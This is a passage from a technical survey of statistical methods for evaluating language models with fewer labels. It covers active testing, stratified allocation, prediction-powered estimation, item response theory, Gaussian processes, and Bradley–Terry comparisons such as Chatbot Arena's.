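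LURE is unbiased only if every untested prompt has some chance of selection. Many acquisition rules always take the prompt with the highest score, so every other prompt has no chance of selection. The estimate then leaves out the failures of any prompt the rule can never select, so it is too low on average.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt uniformly at random some of the time. This removes the bias and limits the weights. If half the selections are uniform, no weight can exceed 2. In the one-test example, this would lower the variance of the estimate from 0.5625 to 0.295 with the bad prediction, but raise it from 0.027 to 0.069 with the good one.

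### Active testing from 2021 to 2025

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) adapted LURE for evaluation. Its acquisition rule selects prompts with probability proportional to a prompt's expected loss, where loss is a numerical measure of how bad an output is. For a yes-or-no verdict, the expected loss is the probability of a failure. A surrogate model predicts this loss, and the tester can retrain the surrogate as labels arrive.

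This rule selects inputs with unpredictable results, which information gain is designed to avoid. When the two were compared on an image classifier, information gain gave less accurate estimates than choosing images on which the classifier's prediction was uncertain. Jailbreak A in the previous section had already had 1,000 runs, but each input in active testing gets only one label, and an unpredictable label counts towards the average as much as any other.

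The rule also differs from Neyman allocation in how it treats near-certain failures. Neyman allocation gives very few tests to a group that always fails, because a few labels reveal the group's average. LURE does not use group averages, and a pass adds nothing to its sum, so the ideal rule tests only prompts that fail, and LURE uses the selection probabilities to estimate how common failures are. This approach works only if the predictions are accurate.

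Kossen and colleagues tested the method on standard labelled image datasets. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate the classifiers' loss equally precisely on the two easier datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The surrogates were ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged.

The accuracy of the estimate depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Using one network's own uncertainty to choose its tests gave a worse estimate than uniform sampling. A network's uncertainty is low on pictures it gets confidently wrong, so it doesn't show that those pictures need testing. A random forest, a simpler kind of model that made different mistakes, was the best surrogate for that network, and an ensemble of five small networks was better than a single larger one.

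Retraining a surrogate after each label would take a great deal of compute for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leaving it unchanged. They also found that the surrogate could be much smaller than the target model, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to help evaluate the 70-billion-parameter version. The tester did not need to run the target model on the whole pool, because the surrogate's uncertainty was good enough to guide the choice of prompts to label.

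On four text-classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and positive film reviews, active testing reduced error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. These tests estimated logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few inputs can dominate the average. Active testing can help more with such a quantity than with a yes-or-no failure rate, although Kossen and colleagues found similar gains when they estimated accuracy on one image dataset.

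The method gave poor estimates on film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for a target of the same size. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews with the highest loss and found that 75% had the wrong label in the dataset. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. Both models were probably confident and correct about the mislabelled reviews, so the acquisition rule seldom selected them. When it did, the wrong label would have produced a large loss multiplied by a large weight. The smaller surrogate worked well on the same task. In a safety evaluation, a judge that occasionally flags harmless outputs could cause similar errors, because a false alarm on a prompt that seemed safe would get a large weight.

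### Why entropy-guided LURE failed on generated answers

In a classification task, a model picks one of a few categories, but most uses of language models require longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method to four benchmarks on which models write out their reasoning before answering. They averaged the surrogate's entropy over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer and used the result to set the selection probabilities for LURE. With 100 labels, this was no better than uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

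Part of the problem was that the researchers measured uncertainty with token entropy, which is high when a model can phrase an answer in many ways, even if it would give the same answer every time. Modern models also tend to be overconfident, which squeezes most of the scores into a narrow range. The researchers therefore tried semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. They had the surrogate answer each prompt ten times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the group frequencies. Ten wordings of one answer have a semantic entropy of zero, while a seven-to-three split between two answers has 0.88 bits.

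LURE still did not consistently beat uniform sampling, and Liu and colleagues conclude that its weights were the cause. The surrogate's uncertainty was only moderately correlated with the target model's, so it was low on many prompts where the target model's was high. These prompts were unlikely to be selected and therefore had large weights, which left the estimate unbiased but made it very unstable, as the bad prediction did in the four-prompt example.

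Their solution was to use the surrogate to form groups instead. Prompts with a semantic entropy of zero make up one group, and four equal groups contain the rest. The method then approximates Neyman allocation, with the number of tests in each group proportional to

Wₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

Here pₕ measures how consistent the surrogate's answers are in group h. It is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The tester samples uniformly within each group and weights the group averages by group size.

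The method is stable largely because of the constant 0.75. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the expression in brackets always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no prompt can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as any other, whereas the probabilities in the four-prompt example differed by a factor of seven. A prompt that the surrogate misjudges ends up in the wrong group but cannot get an extreme weight.

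With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than that of uniform sampling. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average to reach a given accuracy.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Target model | Labels with uniform sampling | Labels with stratified allocation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | Qwen-3.5 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | Qwen-3.5 2B | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
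| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

These savings leave out the surrogate's work. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so the surrogate had to produce more than 120,000 answers to save 74 labels. That is worthwhile if an expert has to write each label but not if a program can mark the answers. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and check, and none measures harmful behaviour.

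Liu and colleagues also used MMLU-Redux to separate the effect of grouping from the effect of allocation. Averaged over five budgets, allocating tests in proportion to group size reduced the squared error to 91% of that of uniform sampling. Their approximation to Neyman allocation reduced it to 84%, and the oracle to 83%. With 100 labels, their method appeared to beat the oracle by 5 points, but the oracle is by construction about the best possible allocation for these groups, so differences of that size at a single budget are probably noise.

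The evidence on LURE is mixed. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) kept the estimator but turned multiple-choice questions into statements for a model to judge true or false. On a set of biomedical questions, selecting by raw entropy gave 4.5 times the error of uniform sampling, consistent with the failure described above. Selecting by a different score, which compares the model's true-or-false prediction with an even split, reduced the error by about 40% across three datasets.

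The reason for this improvement is unclear. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say the score gives less weight to confident answers, but in their formula it is lowest for an even split and rises with confidence. If they ran the formula as written, the rule succeeded by checking answers the model was confident about, and so caught confident mistakes that selection by entropy would rarely test.

### How far to trust a judge's confidence

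In some evaluations, the target model can produce more outputs than people can check. An automatic judge can score every output, but the tester must choose which ones a person should check. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing them on datasets with complete human labels, which provided the right answer. Three of the datasets recorded which of two responses people preferred. A fourth recorded whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers.

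The simplest method was hard to improve on. It sorts the outputs into ten groups by the judge's score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and combines the groups' average human ratings. Without the groups, the squared error was 7–62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for over half of the question-answering systems. Grouping helped more here than proportional sampling did in Liu and colleagues' experiment on MMLU-Redux, probably in part because the judges scored the actual outputs, while the surrogate could only indicate which prompts would be difficult.

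Allocating more labels to the groups in which the judge was uncertain reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, human verdicts never varied within the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels elsewhere added no error. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that every answer in the highest-scoring group had support, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. People found support for only 77% of those answers, so the group still needed many labels.

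The judges' overconfidence was a general problem. The error rose in 26 of 27 cases when Liu, Zou and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, and fell in 20 when they moved the probabilities closer to an even split. The constant 0.75 in the method based on semantic entropy has a similar effect, since it keeps the allocation close to proportional.

The tester can also learn the allocation from a pilot, with every pilot label counted against the budget. An allocation that combined the pilot results with the judge's scores did better than one based on the scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight preference comparisons. For the question-answering systems, the 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true rate in only 88–94% of runs.

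The best number of groups depends on the labeling budget. One preference dataset had four types of task and a budget of 100 labels. Splitting each task into ten groups made 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels each. Splitting each task into five groups gave a lower error.

### Correcting a cheap predictor with scarce labels

Evaluators can also use predictions to adjust the estimate. In a hypothetical example, an automated classifier flags 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs as failures. A person then checks 100 outputs chosen at random and finds 23 failures. The classifier flagged 18% of this sample, compared with 20% of all outputs, so the sample probably contains slightly too few failures. Adding the 2-point difference to the person's 23% gives an estimate of 25%.

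Prediction-powered estimation combines a classifier's verdicts on all 1,000 outputs with a person's labels on a sample of 100. The labels correct for the classifier's mistakes, and the verdicts correct for a sample with unusually many or few failures. If the classifier missed seven failures in the sample and raised two false alarms, the standard error falls from 4.2 percentage points with the labels alone to 3.0, the same reduction as labeling twice as many outputs. A bad classifier does not bias the estimate, but it can increase the variance.

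Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this correction with LURE. Let gₘ be the predicted loss for the m-th test and G the average predicted loss over the whole pool. The estimate is

(1/M) Σ vₘ[yₘ − λ(gₘ − G)]

where yₘ is the true loss and λ controls the strength of the correction. With λ = 0 the formula is ordinary LURE. At the best value of λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of LURE with the same selection probabilities, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore halve the variance, and one of 0.3 would reduce it by only 9%.

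The best λ depends on quantities the tester cannot measure in a single run. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1 for a strong predictor and 0.5 for a doubtful one, or estimating it from the labels as they arrive. Estimating it this way introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of labels grows.

The correction also changes which tests are useful. Ordinary active testing targets inputs with a high loss. Once the estimate includes predictions, an accurately predicted high loss adds little variance. The acquisition rule therefore selects inputs in proportion to the expected size of the whole expression in square brackets, which in practice directs more tests to inputs on which the predictor may be wrong.

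The experiments covered four tabular datasets, on which the models predicted a number, and two sets of images, with a budget of 500 labels. The new method generally had a lower median error than uniform sampling or LURE, but it merely equalled uniform sampling on one image set when λ was 1. Except at some very small budgets, it also beat a method that fills in the untested labels with a surrogate's predictions. Bayesian quadrature is a related way to estimate an average from predictions. On both image sets, uniform sampling was better than ordinary LURE. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think the surrogate predicted the losses poorly and so produced bad weights, the same failure that Liu and colleagues found in language models.

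The method also provides confidence intervals with a mathematical guarantee for large samples. Berrada and colleagues estimated the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses, and their nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time. Resampling treats the tests as independent, but in active testing each selection depends on the earlier ones. In the new experiments, intervals designed to contain the true average loss 90% of the time reached that level on every dataset examined, often with far fewer labels than LURE needed.

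None of these experiments involved language models or harmful outputs, and none of the main comparisons included stratified sampling. The lack of stratified sampling matters because grouping and correction use the same information. On the preference data, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that one form of correction reduced the squared error by 5–38% when the data were not grouped by the judge's scores. With ten groups, the same correction changed the error by less than 1% in either direction. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated using all the human labels, would have removed only 1–5% of the error left after grouping.

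A cheap LLM judge can still help a tester divide human reviews between groups if the judge's quality varies between them and the tester knows where it is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers a case where the judge's scores explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in one group and 10% in another. Sending more of the human reviews to the second group reduced the total number needed by up to 12.9%, compared with reviewing the same share of both.

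## Predicting untested prompts from earlier results

The prompts in a tester's pool have often been run on other models, or on earlier versions of the same one. If the models that failed on one prompt also tended to fail on another, a new model's result on the first is evidence about the second, and the tester may not need to run both. This can save far more tests than careful sampling, but it relies on the new model failing on roughly the same prompts as the earlier ones.

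### Putting models and prompts on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each target model a level θ and each prompt a difficulty β. The probability that the model passes the prompt is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

In a safety test, an acceptable output would count as a pass, as a correct answer does in an exam, and a difficult prompt would be one that many models fail. A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt at its own level, 88% if the prompt is two units easier and 12% if it is two units harder. The tester estimates the difficulties from earlier models' results, a step known as calibration, and then holds them fixed, so a new model's level is the only unknown.

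Computerized adaptive testing chooses prompts that locate this level precisely. Its usual acquisition rule picks the prompt with the highest Fisher information, which compares how steeply the chance of a pass changes with θ to how random the label is. The general formula is (p′)²/[p(1 − p)], where p′ is the slope of p as θ changes. In the Rasch model the slope is itself p(1 − p), so the information is

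I = p(1 − p)

The information a prompt gives about the model's level, θ, is the probability of one outcome times the probability of the other. For a prompt at the model's level, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. For a prompt two units away, it is 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105, which is 42% of the maximum. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 prompts at the model's level, about 240 prompts two units away, or about 1,400 prompts four units away. After each label, the tester re-estimates θ and picks a next prompt whose difficulty is close to the new estimate.

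Like outcome entropy, this rule selects the prompts with the least predictable results, so it can make the same mistake. If every model passes a prompt half the time regardless of its level, the Rasch model gives the prompt a moderate difficulty and the rule selects it for average models, even though the label reveals nothing about θ. The two-parameter model corrects this by giving each prompt a discrimination a, which measures how steeply the chance of a pass rises with the level. The exponent becomes −a(θ − β) and the information becomes a²p(1 − p), so a prompt that every model passes half the time has a score near zero.

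The same parameter helps adaptive tests avoid faulty questions, where strong models' correct answers are often marked wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive tests of 100 questions from MMLU, an academic knowledge benchmark, contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random samples of the same size.

### Why the pass rate on selected prompts is not the pool's

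An adaptive test keeps choosing prompts that the model has about an even chance of passing. If the pool has enough prompts at every difficulty, the model will pass close to 50% of the chosen prompts whether it is good or bad.

Suppose a pool contains 80 prompts of difficulty −3 and 20 of difficulty 0, and the target model's level is 0. The model should pass 95% of the easy prompts and 50% of the hard ones, which comes to 86% of the pool. An adaptive test with a budget of 20 would run all the hard prompts and none of the easy ones, and the model would pass about 10 of the 20.

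LURE's weights cannot repair this, because the easy prompts have no chance of selection. Instead, the tester fills in the missing results with the model's predictions. If N is the number of prompts in the pool and y is 1 for a pass, the estimate is

(1/N) × (sum of y over tested prompts + sum of p over untested prompts)

In the example, the estimate is (10 + 80 × 0.953)/100, which gives the correct 86%. But 76 of the 86 passes in the calculation are predictions. If the new model is unusually weak on the easy prompts, the estimate will be wrong and the error won't be visible in the test results.

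Reporting θ instead of a pass rate avoids the reconstruction but changes what is being estimated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both answered 83.3% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Their estimated θ values were 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the hard questions and the other on the easy ones. The two models are equally good for a company that wants to know how often its chatbot fails on a stated set of prompts. The paper also reports that ranking models by θ instead of accuracy moved 23% of them by more than ten places on one benchmark and 31% on another.

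### What adaptive tests have saved

Hofmann and colleagues separated the benefit of the statistical model from that of adaptive choice. They calibrated a two-parameter model on 102 language models, then tested copies of six others saved at successive stages of training. In one comparison, they used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions, predictions based on the number of correct answers in a random sample were off by 20.0 places on average. Using the statistical model to estimate θ from a random sample reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the average errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so adaptive choice added almost nothing.

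Its main benefit was steadier measurement. With 100 questions, a measure of how much the score jumped between successive copies was 6.1 for the adaptive test, compared with 17.8 for θ from a random sample and 19.8 for counting.

Li and colleagues built a test that uses a third parameter, for lucky guesses, and stops once the standard error of θ is low enough. They calibrated it on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions in the pool and estimated θ more accurately than a test of 100 randomly chosen questions did.

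The advantage is smaller when the goal is to estimate the pass rate. Reconstructed accuracy on HellaSwag was off by an average of 2.0 percentage points with the adaptive test and 2.4 with 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the errors were 2.3 points with 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 with 100 random ones. On WinoGrande, the common-sense test, they were 4.8 with 70 and 4.9 with 100. Adaptive choice therefore saved 30–59% of the questions with similar error. Both methods did poorly on WinoGrande. By the usual standard-error formula, counting the correct answers to 100 random questions gives an average error of at most about 4 points, so reconstruction seems to have made the estimate from 100 random questions worse.

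Calibration also becomes less accurate for newer models. On ARC, a science benchmark, Li and colleagues calibrated the test on models released before May 2024 and tried it on later ones. The average error in reconstructed accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, and rose by the same amount when they held out a family of models with a different architecture.

Many judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends the Rasch model to such scores. The expected score μ follows the same curve as before, and the variance is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring method is. The paper treats the information as μ(1 − μ)/k, so the best prompt is again one with an expected score near 0.5.

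The adaptive method ranked groups of four unseen models on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, using an average of 22 tests per model, or 2% of the full evaluation. It put about 88% of model pairs in the same order as the full evaluation, compared with 81% for random sampling with the same number of tests. It beat random sampling on seven of the nine combinations.

A fixed set of highly discriminating questions was a stronger baseline. It ordered 86% of pairs of models correctly and was the best method on four combinations. But when Balkır and colleagues calibrated on three families of models and tested on three others, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order on TruthfulQA under both scoring methods, while the adaptive test still ordered most pairs correctly. Both approaches need substantial setup because the calibration models have to run the full benchmark.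 The adaptive test makes up for that setup only after about 70 model evaluations.

The most realistic trial comes from Meta, where an AI agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses results from 574 runs of the agent's 519-question benchmark. Each run takes about three hours. The paper calibrates on the first 287 runs and compares methods on the 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in the pass rate, in percentage points.

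| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one level (Rasch) | Adaptive, several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The Rasch test was worse than random sampling at every budget up to 75 questions. A single level cannot represent an agent that is good at finding tables but bad at interpreting them. The version in the last column gives each run several levels and picks the question that most reduces the joint uncertainty about them. With 200 questions, it was as accurate as a random sample of 300 to 350. Hofmann and colleagues, however, got worse results from models with several levels than from one level per benchmark, so the right number of levels probably has to be checked on each pool.

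Meta nevertheless deployed the fixed subset, which has questions of all difficulty levels. The company can run all the questions in parallel and compare successive versions of the agent question by question, whereas an adaptive test needs each result before choosing the next question. On five other families of agents, without recalibration, a 200-question subset had an average error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. She and Lin did not measure how often a shortened test would miss a harmful change in the agent, the error that matters most in deciding whether to release an update.

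### Learning which prompts fail together

Item response theory summarises a model with one level or a few. A Gaussian process makes a separate prediction for each prompt and keeps track of how the predictions are related. It treats the failure scores on the whole pool as jointly normal, with a mean μᵢ for each prompt and a covariance kᵢⱼ for each pair. Earlier models supply both. The mean is their average score on the prompt, and the covariance is positive for two prompts that tended to defeat the same models. After a test of prompt j gives the result y, the prediction for prompt i becomes

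μᵢ + [kᵢⱼ/(kⱼⱼ + σ²)] × (y − μⱼ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single result. An unexpected failure on j therefore raises the prediction for every prompt that has a positive covariance with it.

Bayesian quadrature uses these predictions to estimate an average. The estimate is the mean of the N predictions, and its posterior variance is the sum of all the current covariances, including each prompt's own variance, divided by N²:

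(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ kᵢⱼ

Testing prompt j reduces this variance by

[(1/N) Σᵢ kᵢⱼ]²/(kⱼⱼ + σ²)

The acquisition rule is again expected variance reduction, but one result can now reduce the uncertainty about many prompts.

Suppose a pool has three prompts, each with a predicted failure score of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The first two are rewordings of one attack, with a covariance of 0.2, and the third is unrelated to them. The variance of the average is (0.75 + 0.4)/9, or 0.128. If noise is negligible, testing the first prompt would lower this variance by 0.090, and testing the third would lower it by 0.028, so the tester runs the first. If the model fails on it, the prediction for the second prompt rises to 0.9 and the estimated average to 0.8. The tester then runs the third prompt, because that would lower the variance by 0.028, compared with 0.010 for the second. After these two tests, the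 variance is 0.010, and the second prompt remains untested.

Huang and colleagues apply this method in ProEval. They tested it on 16 models and nine datasets, usually running 1% of the prompts, or 15 for a dataset of 1,500. In their main result, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the datasets, baselines including random sampling and LURE needed 8–65 times as many tests as ProEval to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate.

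ProEval often got that close after one or two tests. One or two results provide very little information about a new model, so nearly all the accuracy must have come from earlier results. The average errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash across all nine datasets support this. The error was 6.7 points with random sampling and a simple count. Using the Gaussian process with randomly chosen prompts reduced it to 2.7, and choosing the prompts by the acquisition rule reduced it further to 1.5. More than three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from the earlier results and the rest from the choice of tests.

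### When the earlier models are a bad guide

Four of the nine datasets concern safety. In these, the target models act as judges, so a failure means that the model disagreed with human safety labels, not that it produced something harmful. The table covers results at a 1% budget for the version of ProEval that uses earlier models' scores on the same prompts.

| Dataset | Material to judge | Models on which ProEval beat random sampling | Largest ProEval error |
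|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Exchanges between users and chatbots | 16 of 16 | 1.2 points |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 12 of 16 | 14.2 points |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 10 of 14 | 14.5 points |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 11 of 16 | 18.4 points |

The ToxicChat results suggest that each model disagreed with the labels on roughly 4–6% of the prompts, so the earlier models' average was already a good estimate for any new model. On DICES, ProEval did worse than random sampling for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Its error for Gemini 3 Flash was 18.4 points, compared with an average of 6.0 for random samples of the same size.

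Statisticians call this negative transfer: earlier data make the estimate worse than it would be without them. It can happen because, when the covariances come from earlier scores, every prediction is the earlier models' average plus some combination of their departures from it. The surrogate cannot represent a failure pattern that no such combination reproduces. When Huang and colleagues estimated the error rate of Gemma 3 12B, a small model, on school mathematics problems, ProEval was off by 29.8 points and random sampling by 6.3. In a separate experiment on the same problems, with only two source models at a time, the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best.

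To guard against this, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only the earlier models in the target model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. Grouping requires the target model to have results on other benchmarks, so for a completely new model the experiments used all the earlier models. It also assumes that models with similar results elsewhere will fail on similar prompts in the new test, but two models could perform similarly in mathematics and reading after very different safety training.

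A tester with no earlier results for a set of prompts can base the covariances on similarity of wording instead, though this worked less well. Without earlier results on the benchmark or a record for the target model, ProEval beat random sampling on six of the nine datasets for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its error on DICES was 26.0 points, against 10.0 for random sampling.

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but only if the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores. Their limit on the error is useful only when there are many more earlier models than prompts. Their experiments did not meet this condition, with 16 models and 700–2,000 prompts per dataset. A company that has saved results from thousands of training checkpoints might meet it, though the checkpoints would resemble one another much more than they resembled an outside model.

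### Prompts that every earlier model refused

None of the four studies of item response theory tested whether models refuse harmful requests, where these methods are most likely to mislead. Suppose 15 earlier models all refused a request for weapons instructions. In the Rasch model the prompt is extremely easy, so p is close to 1 and the information is close to zero. The procedure of Li and colleagues would drop the prompt from the pool, because it discards every question that more than 95% of earlier models answered correctly.

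An exam can reasonably drop a question that everyone answers correctly, because it does not help to rank the students. But in a safety evaluation, if every earlier model refused a prompt, a failure on it would be new. The failure could come from a mistake in training, a new ability or an attack that works only on the model being tested, and it could matter more than many failures on prompts that models are already known to mishandle.

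Fifteen refusals are also fairly weak evidence that other models will refuse. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to 18% of comparable models could still fail on that prompt, at the 95% confidence level. Even this figure assumes that the 15 models are independent, but several usually come from the same company.

If every earlier model refused a prompt, the version of ProEval that relies on earlier scores predicts with certainty that the next model will refuse it too. The prompt's mean failure score is zero, and so are its variance and its covariance with every other prompt. Testing it cannot reduce the variance of the average, so the acquisition rule gives it no priority. If the tester ran it anyway and the model failed, the update formula would treat the failure as noise and leave every prediction unchanged, including the one for that prompt. Covariances based on wording avoid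 this problem because they give every prompt some uncertainty.

Prompts that defeat only strong models present a similar problem. A weak model may pass a test containing an encoded harmful request because it cannot read the request, while a stronger model decodes it and complies. The chance of a pass then falls as the model's level rises. Li and colleagues remove questions with this pattern, as do Balkır and colleagues, because in an exam it usually indicates a faulty question.

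She and Lin's study gives some evidence that assuming consistent results will stay the same can lead to errors. One of their methods reused the old verdict for any question with a stable record and ran the rest. In its strictest form, it reused verdicts only for questions that had always passed or always failed in the previous week, about 95 of the 519. The estimated pass rate was still off by 0.81 percentage points on average, equivalent to about four wrong verdicts among those 95. Random sampling had a lower error with slightly fewer questions. These results come from routine updates to a single agent, and a change of model could alter many more verdicts.

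An invented example shows how large the error could be in a safety test. In a pool of 1,000 harmful requests, every earlier model refused 900, and results on the other 100 were mixed. A fault in training makes the new model comply with 90 of the 900, and it also complies with 30 of the 100, so its true failure rate is 12%. An adaptive test of 50 prompts draws all of them from the 100 with mixed results and assumes that the new model refuses the 900. Even if it predicts the rest of the 100 perfectly, it reports a failure rate of 3%. A uniform sample of 50 prompts would include about 45 of the 900 and would have less than a 1% chance of missing the fault.

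The tester can keep most of the reduction in testing by treating the 900 prompts as a separate group and sampling from them at random. If the model fails on a tenth of them, 29 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but rarer failures would take more tests to find. The other 21 tests can go to the mixed prompts, where the earlier results are more useful. The tester then estimates the large group's failure rate from the random sample, without using the earlier models' predictions. Hofmann and colleagues advise refitting the statistical model regularly as new results arrive, and She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark from time to time to check the shortened test against it.

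## Choosing which models to compare next

To rank models, testers often show a judge two models' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, instead of marking each answer as a pass or a failure. The tester then has to choose which pair of models to compare in each test. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so 5,000 comparisons spread evenly would give each pair only about four. But the tester doesn't need many comparisons of every pair, because each result is also indirect evidence about other pairs. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will probably beat C.

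### The information in one comparison

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for such data in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a score θ, and the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is the Rasch formula from the previous section with a second model in place of the prompt, so the information in one result is again

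I = p(1 − p)

Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

| Elo gap | Chance that the stronger model wins | Information in one result | Comparisons needed to match 100 between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 303 |
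| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 2,550 |

When two models are rated within 200 points of each other, the size of the gap makes little difference to how informative a comparison is. At a gap of 400 points, a comparison gives a third as much information as one between equally rated models, and at 800 points the higher-rated model is almost certain to win.

### Why the closest pair is not always the best test

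An even match can still be a poor choice if the tester has already run it hundreds of times. The gain from one more comparison depends on p(1 − p) and on v, the posterior variance of the difference between the two scores. If the posterior is roughly normal, the information gain about all the scores together, in bits, is

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v)

The log-determinant gain is the amount by which one more comparison of models i and j would increase the log-determinant of the information matrix. This matrix combines the evidence about all the score differences, and its determinant grows as the scores become more certain. The comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)v, where p is the predicted probability that i beats j and v = Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ is the variance of the difference between their scores. Σ is the inverse of the information matrix and holds the variances and covariances of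 the scores. Because Σ reflects every result so far, v takes account of indirect evidence, such as how i and j performed against other models.

Suppose a judge has compared models A and B 400 times and models B and C 20 times, but has never compared A with C.

| Pair | Comparisons so far | Estimated Elo gap | Standard error of the gap | p(1 − p) | Gain from one more comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
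| A and B | 400 | 10 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0018 bits |
| B and C | 20 | 200 | 91 | 0.183 | 0.0352 bits |
| A and C | 0 | 210 | 93 | 0.177 | 0.0354 bits |

A and B are the closest pair, but a comparison involving C would yield about 20 times as much information. Closeness does not affect the gain for B and C. The only evidence about that pair is its 20 direct comparisons, so v is 1/[20p(1 − p)], the two p(1 − p) terms cancel, and the gain is ½ log₂(1 + 1/20). Closeness affects the gain only when some of the evidence about a pair is indirect or comes from a prior.

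The log-determinant gain measures how much a comparison would reduce uncertainty about the models' scores, so a tester who wants only their order may choose differently. C has about a 1% chance of actually being better than B, while B has a 28% chance of actually being better than A. Only the order of A and B is in doubt, so comparing them might be the better choice. But establishing a 10-point lead with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 comparisons in total, and for many purposes it would be more sensible to call them equal.

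### Chatbot Arena's rule

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's first 240,000 votes, which came from about 90,000 people and covered 50 models. When experts judged a sample of these comparisons, they agreed with the visitors 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time.

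The site chose each pair at random, with a probability proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and σ² is the estimated variance of its results. Since σ/√n is the standard error of the pair's win rate, the formula gives the expected fall in that standard error from one more vote. The rule therefore favours pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most. For large n the weight is close to σ/(2n^1.5), so it falls quickly as votes accumulate. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes gets about 8 times the weight of one with 400.

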